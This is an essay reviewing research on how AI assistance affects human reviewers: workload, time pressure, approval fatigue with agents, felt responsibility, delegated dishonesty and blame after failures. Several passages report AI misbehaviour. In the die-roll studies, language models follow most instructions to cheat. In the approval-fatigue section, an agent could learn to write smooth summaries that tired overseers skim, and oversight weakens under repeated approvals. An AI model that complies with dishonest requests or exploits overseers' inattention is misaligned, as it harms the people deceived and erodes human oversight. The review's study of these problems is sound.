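Researchers can learn more about how AI tires people by watching them work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying an American technology company with 200 employees and published their first findings in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that she was regularly on site, sat in on meetings and held more than 40 interviews.

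Employees did more work with AI instead of finishing the same work sooner. They took on tasks that would once have belonged to somebody else, and they sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, which removed some of the natural pauses in their day. They also kept several jobs going at once. Ranganathan and Ye, quoted by Willison (2026) in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describe people writing code by hand while an AI system wrote another version, or running several AI agents in parallel. Often nobody had asked them to do any of this. They talked about momentum while they were working, but looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and more stretched.

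If this is typical, AI may tire people mainly by giving them more to do and fewer breaks, even if checking its work is no harder than other work. But the study had no comparison group without AI, and a technology company whose staff can try any tool they like is an unusual workplace. Ye warns that constant switching can impair judgement and increase errors, but observation and interviews are weak evidence for that.

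The loan officer has less freedom to take on extra work, because the bank decides how many applications she gets. But the bank could have the same effect by raising her quota from 40 to 60 when it buys the software. She would then be more tired, and someone who surveyed her could easily blame the AI system rather than the higher quota.

### Do tired or hurried people check less?

Experiments have found that tired or hurried reviewers may make the task easier either by accepting whatever the system recommends or by ignoring it altogether.

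Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 people spend 20 minutes prescribing medicine to sick aliens. For each alien, people worked through a set of logical rules to find the right medicine. Some had no AI, some saw an AI recommendation from the start of each case, and some saw it only after giving their own answer. Half the participants also saw two timers, one counting down the session and one showing a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien.

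The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best medicine 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. People scored one mark for the best medicine and half a mark for the second-best. The table gives their average scores as percentages, and how often they followed a recommendation that was wrong or second-best:

| Group | Score without timers | Score with timers | Flawed advice followed without timers | Flawed advice followed with timers |
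| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Recommendation shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the recommendation from the start, as the loan officer does, those in a hurry followed flawed advice much more often. This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that pressure makes people check less. But hurry lowered their scores by only three points, compared with 15 for people without AI. The AI would have scored 70 per cent by itself, and hurried people without it scored 51, so relying on it more was a sensible response to having less time.

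In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes for the same 159 people. Those who saw the recommendation first followed flawed advice 56 per cent of the time with timers and 51 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference may have been small partly because people who had worked with the timers seemed to keep working quickly after the timers disappeared. If loan officers do the same, a morning rush could affect how they review applications for the rest of the day.

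Professionals seem to react to time pressure in a similar way, though less strongly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first without help and again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates, and they had limited time for half of the images. About 7 per cent of the time, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The time limit did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

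The experts also moved further towards the AI system's estimate when they were short of time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to use the same data, measures this on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). The average was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one. If an expert first estimated that 40 per cent of the cells were tumour cells and the AI system estimated 60, she would settle on about 50 per cent without a time limit and about 51 with one. Neither figure is a sign of blind trust, because it is usually wise to average one's own estimate with an equally good independent one.

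Other research points the opposite way. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change their minds. When they had less time for this last step, they usually relied on the AI less. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two, the radiologists found reconciling the AI's findings with their own so demanding that they stopped considering the AI's. The same article cites research in which doctors who got large numbers of automated alerts accepted fewer of them.

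These results may conflict less than they appear to. Hurried or burdened people could be taking whichever course needs less work. That would mean accepting a recommendation already on the screen, keeping an answer they have just given, or, for a radiologist who has read the scan anyway, ignoring the software. It would also explain why Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chatbot slightly less often when they had only 30 seconds, since they had to type a question first. But this explanation doesn't fit every result, because the people in the alien experiment who answered first also followed flawed advice somewhat more often under time pressure. None of the researchers set out to test this idea.

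On this account, the loan officer is more likely to rely on the software when she is busy, because she can accept "decline" with one click but has to open a file and write a justification to overrule it. She might ignore the software if it gave her a ten-page report on each applicant.

Difficult cases seem to increase reliance too. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to identify what was in blurry pictures, first alone and then with an AI system that was right 80 per cent of the time. They used scalp electrodes to estimate how much mental effort each picture took. On pictures that took little effort, people and the AI together did better than either alone. On the demanding pictures, people tended to go along with the AI's mistakes, and the combination lost its advantage.

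This finding is about difficult decisions rather than tired reviewers. When a picture is very blurry, even a well-rested person has little basis for noticing that the AI is wrong. But the finding is relevant to the credit officers in Baer and Schnall's research, whose bank used an algorithm to handle most of the straightforward requests. This kind of automation leaves people with the cases in which they are most likely to accept a mistake.

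### The missing experiment

In all of these experiments, the researchers hurried people or gave them harder problems. None of the experiments tested whether people accept more wrong recommendations after a long run of decisions has tired them. The claim that decision fatigue is a cause of automation bias depends on that effect, and the evidence for it is thin.

Some writers treat the link as established. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The paper is an overview and reports no test of its own. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* comes closer to testing the link. It concerns naval operators who search sea-floor data for threats, using software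 that points out likely targets. But these operators are tired from being awake for a long time, which is sleepiness rather than decision fatigue.

Records from ordinary work are a poor substitute for an experiment because wrong recommendations are too rare. If 2 per cent of the bank's recommendations are wrong, the loan officer sees about 1.2 wrong ones a day, or 24 in a month of 20 working days. Suppose she accepts six of the 12 she sees in the first half of the day and nine of the 12 she sees in the second half. Even an increase that large, from 50 to 75 per cent, could easily be chance.

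Researchers could avoid this problem by planting wrong recommendations at random points in the queue and logging which files the officers opened. They would also need a second group working without recommendations, since a tired officer may judge files worse even when she reads every page. If officers in the first group opened fewer files late in the day, they would be checking less. If they opened just as many but missed more of the planted errors, and the second group's judgement declined by a similar amount, the AI system would explain little of the decline.

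### Approval fatigue

AI agents produce a different kind of queue, because their users are supposed to approve the risky steps of a task as they come up. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy up a customer database. The agent asks permission to read a folder, install a program, run a command and then delete 400 duplicate records, waiting each time for her to click "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who do this repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue.

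These requests are often harder to judge than loan applications, because they make sense only as part of a longer plan. Deleting 400 duplicates is fine if the agent identified them correctly ten steps earlier. To know whether it did, the manager has to keep its plan and previous actions in mind, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who cope by taking shortcuts. The developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Every refusal also delays work the manager wants finished.

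Some careless approvals may come from habit rather than fatigue. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless requests has learned that requests are nearly always harmless, and she may click "approve" without reading even when she is well rested. A break would restore a tired reviewer's attention but would do little to change a habit. One way to distinguish the two would be to plant a few harmful requests and compare how many she catches after a night's sleep with how many she catches late in the day.

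A high approval rate also doesn't show whether a reviewer is reading the requests. If 98 of an agent's 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 98, only two fewer than someone who approves everything without reading it.

Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial processes in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its human operator practises the work and the less she knows about what is going on. This leaves her poorly prepared when the system fails, which is when people need her most.

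Human review can get worse because reviewers lose attention or skill. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research showing that people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. It also describes how operators of very reliable systems come to underestimate the chance of an error. Skill declines more slowly, over months or years. A loan officer who has signed recommendations for two years has rarely judged an application from scratch, so she may read the plumber's whole file and still fail to see that seasonal work explains his income. Rest would not help with that, and she would need practice at judging applications herself.

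Mitchell and colleagues go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, an agent could learn to write smooth summaries that are easy to skim. This is plausible, but their position paper presents no new data. It combines findings about pilots, students writing essays with a chatbot and developers supervising agents, and these groups may not lose the same abilities for the same reasons.

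They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she is expected to authorize. That is a good reason to think agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people get worse at supervising them. To show that, researchers would have to test the same users before and after several months of approving requests, and compare them with similar people who had done the work themselves.

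### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to pick out certain claims for denial. The software compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two were not on Cigna's list of acceptable pairs, it set the claim aside, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

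This comes to about 100 hours for all 300,000 claims, less than a third of one doctor's working hours over two months. If the doctors had spent a full minute on some claims and no time on the others, they could have read at most 6,000, or 2 per cent. To spend two minutes on every claim, Cigna would have needed about 30 doctors working on nothing else.

Fatigue cannot explain an average review time of 1.2 seconds, because even a rested doctor cannot read a medical record that fast. The software let doctors sign many denials at once, so the process allowed them to skip the reading. Money is a likely reason for this design, since an insurer saves on each claim it denies and would have to pay doctors to read them. This is an inference about the company, however, and the average time doesn't show what any individual doctor wanted.

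Cigna called ProPublica's account biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that no patient goes without care because of the reviews, since they take place after treatment. It also said that the software matches codes and uses no AI. If so, these were not strictly AI-assisted decisions, although the doctors were in the same position as any reviewer who signs off on a software recommendation. The timing of the reviews addresses the worry that patients missed treatment, but not the complaint that no doctor had considered their claims, and a patient whose insurer refuses to pay after treatment may have to pay for it herself.

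### Job centres in Poland

Polish job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what kinds of help they could get. A clerk asked each person a series of questions and entered the answers, and the software chose the category. Clerks could change the category, but official figures showed that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases.

Tiredness during the day can explain very little of this. Even if clerks made half of their decisions while they were fresh, and every change came from that half, they would have changed only about 1.2 per cent of the categories in it.

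The low figure does not prove neglect, however. Clerks may have agreed with most of the categories, and there was no obvious right answer to compare them with, since a category was a judgement about how much help someone needed. The official figure could also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who expected the computer to put someone in the wrong category could have changed one of the answers instead of overruling the result.

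Unlike Cigna's doctors, the clerks had the person in front of them, so they had some chance to form their own view. But their incentives probably encouraged them to accept the computer's category. A clerk who changes the category may have to defend the decision to her supervisor, but if she accepts it, she can point to the screen. A wrong category mostly harms the unemployed person, who may lose access to a training course and never find out that the clerk could have changed the result.

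The loan officer has eight minutes for each file, so she could read it, whereas Cigna's process ruled out reading. She might have skipped the plumber's file because she was tired that afternoon, because she had got out of the habit of reading files months ago, or because she wanted to avoid writing a justification. If the bank's records show that she opens as few files at nine in the morning as at four in the afternoon, more breaks are unlikely to change much.

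## Do people feel and act less responsible when AI takes part?

The usual explanation of poor review also depends on the assumption that people feel less responsible for a result when they rely on an AI system. Many people assume that those who feel less responsible will behave worse. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but mostly in games and seldom in the same experiment.

### Measuring a feeling

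Faas and colleagues gave their drone supervisors a questionnaire that included the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." People respond to such statements after the event, when they have had time to think about who else was involved and how their answer will look. A loan officer who rates her own responsibility as low may feel that the software decided, or she may prefer to think so.

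Psychologists also use an indirect measure that is harder to adjust in this way. It measures the sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through one's own action. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and his colleagues found that when people act voluntarily and the action has a clear effect, they judge the two to be closer together in time than they were. This is called temporal binding, or intentional binding. When the movement is involuntary, people judge the gap to be longer than it was. Suppose a person presses a key and hears a tone 800 milliseconds later. If she estimates the gap at 700 milliseconds when she chose to press the key, and at 850 when a machine moved her finger, researchers take the difference as a sign that she felt she caused the tone in the first case.

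Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) explain in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* that binding is supposed to measure a feeling of agency that people have without reflecting on it, while ratings are supposed to measure a judgement that they form afterwards.

Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency at all. Some experiments have found binding when one event caused another and nobody acted intentionally, and others have found about as much of it for involuntary movements as for voluntary ones. People may therefore judge two events to be closer together in time because they think one caused the other. *Forced Yet Free* (2026) cites a paper titled *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*. Defenders of the measure reply that a well-matched comparison can isolate the part of the effect that comes from acting on purpose.

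Binding is also of limited practical use for studying AI-assisted decisions, because the experiments use gaps of about a second and the plumber's refusal reaches him days after the officer clicks "decline". Researchers could measure how strongly she connects her click with a message on the screen, but not with his losing the loan.

### A crash that nobody could prevent

In the drone experiment, 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm sounded because something had gone wrong, such as a change in the weather. When the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and people had seven seconds to select one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the rest.

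In the first nine videos the system was always right, so people who had only one action available just had to click it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Faas and colleagues arranged this so that everyone would have at least one failure, and then asked people how responsible they felt for it.

People with one available action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also thought that they had done less to cause the crash and that they knew less about why it happened. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four or six actions. Likewise, only the group with one action was more accurate than the others over the first nine videos.

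Reducing six actions to two did not help, which is odd because even someone clicking at random should do better with fewer wrong actions to choose from. One possible reason is that the system removed the most unsuitable actions first. If people rarely chose those when all six were available, removing them would have prevented few mistakes.

Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so people with six actions had no more control over it than people with one. They still felt more responsible, because they seemed to have a choice. The people with one action were arguably the only ones who judged their position correctly. A high responsibility rating is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer had control. A company could probably make its reviewers feel responsible by giving them two options, even if neither helped.

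Faas and colleagues also warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which are options that cannot resolve the situation. Everyone in the experiment had one, since they could always reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Having this option evidently did not make people offered a single action feel as responsible as those offered more.

Both of the loan officer's options matter, because the plumber gets his loan if she clicks "approve". The experiment therefore gives little reason to think she would feel less responsible merely because the system recommends "decline". She might feel less responsible if overruling it took so much paperwork that declining seemed her only practical option. But the comparison is loose, because the drone system removed options, while hers only recommends one.

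The paper is inconsistent about whether people who felt less responsible held the AI system more responsible instead. According to the abstract, ratings of the system's and its developer's responsibility did not differ between groups. The results section confirms this for the developer but reports a significant difference in ratings of the system between people with one action and people with six. The wording leaves it unclear which group gave the higher ratings. If ratings of the system stayed the same when people had fewer choices, the restriction lowered the total responsibility they assigned, and they perceived something like a responsibility gap. If the ratings rose, people shifted some responsibility from themselves to the system.

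### A partner called Bobby

People can feel less in control when an AI system takes part, even if it leaves them all their options. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) asked people to stop a growing circle by pressing a key. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. People sometimes played alone and sometimes with "Bobby", a smiling emoji controlled by a simple program that sometimes stopped the circle when it was already large.

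After each round, people rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. They also held down a key to reproduce their estimate of the time between the tone that marked the stop and the circle's change of colour. The table gives this reproduced interval as a percentage of the real one, so a lower figure means stronger binding. It covers only rounds in which the person stopped the circle, so the person's action was the same whether or not Bobby was there.

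| Experiment | Control, alone | Control, with Bobby | Interval, alone | Interval, with Bobby |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (123 people) | 69 | 63 | 98% | 91% |
| Second (102 people) | 72 | 62 | 89% | 84% |

When Bobby could act, people said they had less control, but binding, the implicit measure, suggested a stronger sense of agency. The evidence is much better for the drop in reported control. Across both experiments, the data on control were more than 1,000 times as probable if Bobby made a difference as if he did not, while the data on binding were only about three times as probable.

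In the second experiment, Le and colleagues added rounds in which Bobby could watch but not act. People rated their control almost as high as when they played alone (70 against 72), so Bobby's ability to intervene seems to be what mattered. This is less clear for binding, which was 87 per cent in these rounds and did not differ reliably from binding when people played alone or with an active Bobby.

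Le and colleagues compare the fall in control to the bystander effect, in which people feel less obliged to call for help when others could do it too. They suggest that binding increased because pressing the key had become more of a choice. A person playing alone had to stop the circle or lose the maximum, but a person playing with Bobby could have left it to him.

The type of machine may also matter. Le and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Francesca Ciardo and others in which people stopped a balloon from bursting. Participants reported less control when they worked with a robot, but not with a mechanical pump. People seem to share control more readily with something that appears to act on purpose. A chatbot that discusses an application with the loan officer might therefore make her feel less responsible than a plain score would, although the experiments did not test this.

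*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a study from the Belgian Royal Military Academy, used a situation with much graver consequences. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI system and with a conservative one. The systems influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases, and the cadets said they felt less responsible with either system.

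The cadets reported less responsibility with AI than without it. An implicit measure of their agency rose, as in the experiment with Bobby, but the increase was in morally difficult situations compared with others. The results therefore match only partly, because this experiment does not show that working with AI strengthened the cadets' implicit sense of agency.

### What could the split mean?

Didion and colleagues found the opposite split when people gave a computer instructions. In their first experiment, a person pressed a key, the computer responded with a spoken command in a synthetic voice, and an outcome followed. The second made the task a game so that people would care more about the outcome. People showed an implicit sense of agency for the computer's response but not for the outcome. But they still judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction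 was specific.

One explanation is that both measures work and that people keep track of two things. The person playing with Bobby knows that she pressed the key, but when she thinks about how much control she had, she also considers that Bobby could have pressed it. Similarly, the loan officer can be sure that she clicked "decline" and still regard the refusal as partly the software's.

Alternatively, binding may measure perceived causation, attention or something else that has little to do with responsibility. In that case, the increase with Bobby would not show that people felt more responsible at any level. The evidence for the increase is also weak, so it may have been mostly chance. Ratings are probably the better guide to how reviewers see their own part in a decision, since they come from asking people about it.

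Being told what to do may affect people differently from getting help. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* describes earlier findings that binding weakens when people act on someone else's orders. This fits Le and colleagues' idea that having a choice strengthens binding. It also suggests that a loan officer whose manager requires her to accept every recommendation is in a different psychological position from one who may use the software as she likes.

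Some people follow an AI system without feeling any less responsible. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports interviews with people who had seen an AI system's views on moral decisions. They treated its answers as a guide to the correct choice but did not think they had given up their own agency. One said of the decision that "the authorship was mine". People may misjudge what influenced them, but the interviews are evidence that relying on an AI system doesn't automatically make people feel less responsible.

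### Asking a machine to cheat

People might also use a machine to do things that they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report the results of ten die rolls and paid them a cent for each point they reported. Reporting a six after rolling a one therefore earned someone an extra five cents. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to report for them in one of three ways:

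| Who reported | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person | Report each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | State what it should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of examples, from honest to always reporting six | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

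In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to most people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. That is hard to avoid for someone who writes "if the roll is one, report six". If she turns a dial towards profit instead, she never has to state the lie and can tell herself that she did not know exactly what the machine would do.

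This explanation is plausible, but the percentages are not quite comparable. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so about 14 per cent of people would have been honest if they had set it at random, close to the actual 15 per cent. Random choice among the three sets of examples would have made 33 per cent honest. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers instead of the share of honest people, but a carelessly set dial would raise those numbers too. The low share of honest people with the dial therefore probably exaggerates how many would deliberately cheat when they can give a vague instruction.

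Other results from the same research suggest that the vagueness of the instruction matters more than whether a machine carries it out. When 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked this of machines more than of humans. Another experiment taxed people's earnings and gave the tax to the Red Cross. On average, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but reliable difference.

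About half of the participants used the machine, whichever method of instructing it they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to use it when they could instruct it in a vaguer way, through examples or a goal.

Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded to dishonest requests. Human agents followed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) followed about 60 to 95 per cent. These models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. Still, a clerk's refusal to falsify a form gives her manager a reason to reconsider, which is missing when a machine complies.

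These experiments provide little evidence about what people felt. Köbis and colleagues asked many questions about moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. People may have felt less responsible when they used the dial, or just as responsible but less likely to be caught.

The die-roll experiments apply more to the loan officer's superiors than to her, because she receives recommendations and does not instruct the system. An executive who would never write "refuse people with irregular incomes" might readily ask for software that maximizes profit, and get a system that refuses those people.

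### Handing over a moral choice

People may want to avoid a moral decision even when they gain nothing by avoiding it. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed in 2012 that people sometimes delegate such decisions to another person, and that this shifts responsibility in their own eyes and those of others. Delegating also led to more selfish results and less punishment for the person who delegated.

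In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether an AI system can serve the same purpose. They asked 800 people, mainly students, to choose between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Hüholt and Szech carried out the decisions of one participant in ten. Depending on their group, people could hand the decision to either another participant or an AI system before choosing. If they did, they would never learn which charity received the money.

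In one study, 17 per cent of people delegated the decision when they could give it to an AI system, compared with 6.75 per cent when they could give it to a person. In a second study, with samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8 per cent delegated to AI and 18.3 per cent to a person. This is surprising because people usually say they do not want AI to make moral decisions.

The people who delegated in the first study also explained why. About 400 people had each option, so the percentages that Hüholt and Szech report correspond to these numbers:

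| | AI system | Another person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who delegated | 68 | 27 |
| Said the delegate would decide better | 30 | 1 |
| Said they wanted to hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |

Nearly the same number of people said they wanted to hand over responsibility in each case. The AI system attracted more people mainly because they thought it would make a better decision. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that people prefer AI because it relieves them of more responsibility.

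Hüholt and Szech suspect that people persuaded themselves that the AI was wiser than they were. This is easy to believe when you know little about the system, whereas leaving a moral choice to a random stranger is hard to justify. Participants had no information about how good the system was. It was a neural network trained on other participants' choices, so there was no special reason to expect better decisions from it.

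To test their suspicion, Hüholt and Szech made the choice real for some people in the second study and hypothetical for others. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do so more when the decision has real consequences. Delegation to an AI system did rise, from 25.9 per cent for hypothetical choices to 29.7 per cent for real ones. Delegation to a person fell from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent, which the researchers had not expected. People who could delegate to AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of five, against 2.63), while people who could delegate to a person gave AI the same rating in both cases.

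The ratings fit the theory that people persuade themselves to trust AI when they want to avoid a decision, but the difference is small. People also gave the ratings after choosing whether to delegate, so a favourable view of AI may have been an excuse for that choice rather than a cause of it.

The evidence on felt responsibility is weaker still. People who delegated rated their responsibility about 0.76 of a point out of five lower than people who didn't, and this gap was 0.24 of a point larger with AI than with a person. But participants chose whether to delegate, and those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to do so. People who had an AI system available also started from ratings 0.16 of a point higher than those who had a person available, so people who delegated to AI ended up only about 0.08 of a point below people who delegated to another person.

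Difficulty had a larger effect than any of this. In the second study, 41.0 per cent of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8 per cent of those who found it very easy. This resembles what Steffel and Williams found for everyday choices, though here too people rated the difficulty themselves.

### Mixed results elsewhere

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman found more direct signs that people use AI to excuse selfishness. They gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT in making the transfer. About 35 per cent did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. People who were generally more considerate of others were the most likely to involve ChatGPT, so the difference did not arise simply because selfish people liked using it. But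 some may have already decided to keep more of the money and then used ChatGPT to ease their conscience, in which case it did not change what they did.

Other experiments have found no effect or the opposite one. Hüholt and Szech mention work by Kirchkamp and Strobel, who found no significant difference in how responsible people felt between all-human teams and teams that combined people and a machine. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, the people on the receiving end behaved about as considerately when someone had chosen to delegate a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random.

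*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people more cooperative. In a collective risk dilemma, group members must each give up some money to avoid a loss for everyone. Someone who instructs an agent in advance may be less tempted to back out later, whereas someone who uses a machine to report die rolls can gain personally by cheating. The effect of delegation on moral behavior probably depends on what people want from the machine.

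The claim with the least evidence is that people check less because they feel less responsible. The drone experiment measured both felt responsibility and accuracy, and the people who felt least responsible made the best decisions. The system had left them only the right action, so they had nothing to check. At a bank where the system is sometimes wrong, an officer who feels that the software decides might well leave more files unchecked, but she might equally start skipping checks out of habit and only later conclude that the decisions are not really hers.

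A bank could examine this by asking its officers each week how responsible they feel for a few randomly chosen decisions and comparing their answers with a log of the files they opened. It would have to ask before anyone knew how the loans had turned out, because an officer who learns that she refused a good customer may remember the software's part better than her own. Hüholt and Szech cite research by Dong and Bocian in which people judging joint wrongdoing by a human and an AI system held the AI more responsible when they were the human involved than when someone else was.

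## Who is blamed, and who must answer in law, when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong?

Other people will judge the loan officer for the refusal of the plumber's loan, whatever she feels about it herself, because her name is on the letter. The plumber may not know that software was involved, let alone who built it or chose its cut-off, and he doesn't know how many files she had to get through that day.

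In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator nearest to a failure to the crumple zone of a car. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, just as a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

### Air France Flight 447

One of Elish's cases is a 2009 crash in which a plane flying from Brazil to France went down in the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them, so the pilots had to take over, in a mode that no longer prevented dangerous manoeuvres. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots learn to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and the plane was high enough for this to work. It hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

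The pilots made a basic mistake, but the plane's design made it harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point, one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where they monitored more than they flew. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had started replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

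French investigators described a combination of causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks the official rules encourage people to blame the pilots. Under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and federal regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If the autopilot hands over as designed and the plane then crashes, only the pilot has failed under these rules.

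Elish does not claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and people sued the manufacturer. The technicians could learn that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiries. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicized accident. Her comparison also suggests that operators are more exposed to blame when they seem to have had a chance to step in. The loan officer had such a chance, because she could have opened the plumber's file.

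But an operator who had a chance to step in may also deserve some of the blame. In another of Elish's cases, an experimental Uber self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. According to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), a court heard that the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme at the time. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that American accident investigators saw her failure as the main cause, but also found that Uber's decisions had contributed and that the company had not dealt with its operators' complacency. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver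 in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so she had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" suggests. But Uber had asked her to watch a system that usually works and react within seconds when it doesn't, which people do badly. Blaming her is a mistake only if it leads people to overlook Uber's role.

### Blaming the human or the machine

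Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people to test whether people blame a worker more when her partner is a machine, which accident reports cannot show. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story did not indicate which member had caused it.

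Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the employee. Some imagined themselves as the employee.

| Experiment | Whom people judged | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (302 people) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Second (602 people), serious harm | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
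| Second, minor harm | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Third (296 people) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Fourth (601 people) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Fourth | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, people held the employee more responsible when her partner was an AI system, by about ten points on average. The paper's summary table gives 65.6 instead of 64.6 for serious harm, which makes little difference.

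This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people felt less in control or less responsible when an AI system took part. But those experiments mostly compared working with AI to working alone, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Someone who works alone would presumably take all of the responsibility for a mistake. In the third experiment, people took 48 or 49 points of the responsibility when they had a human colleague and 59 with an AI system. Either kind of partner may make people feel less responsible, but a human partner has the larger effect.

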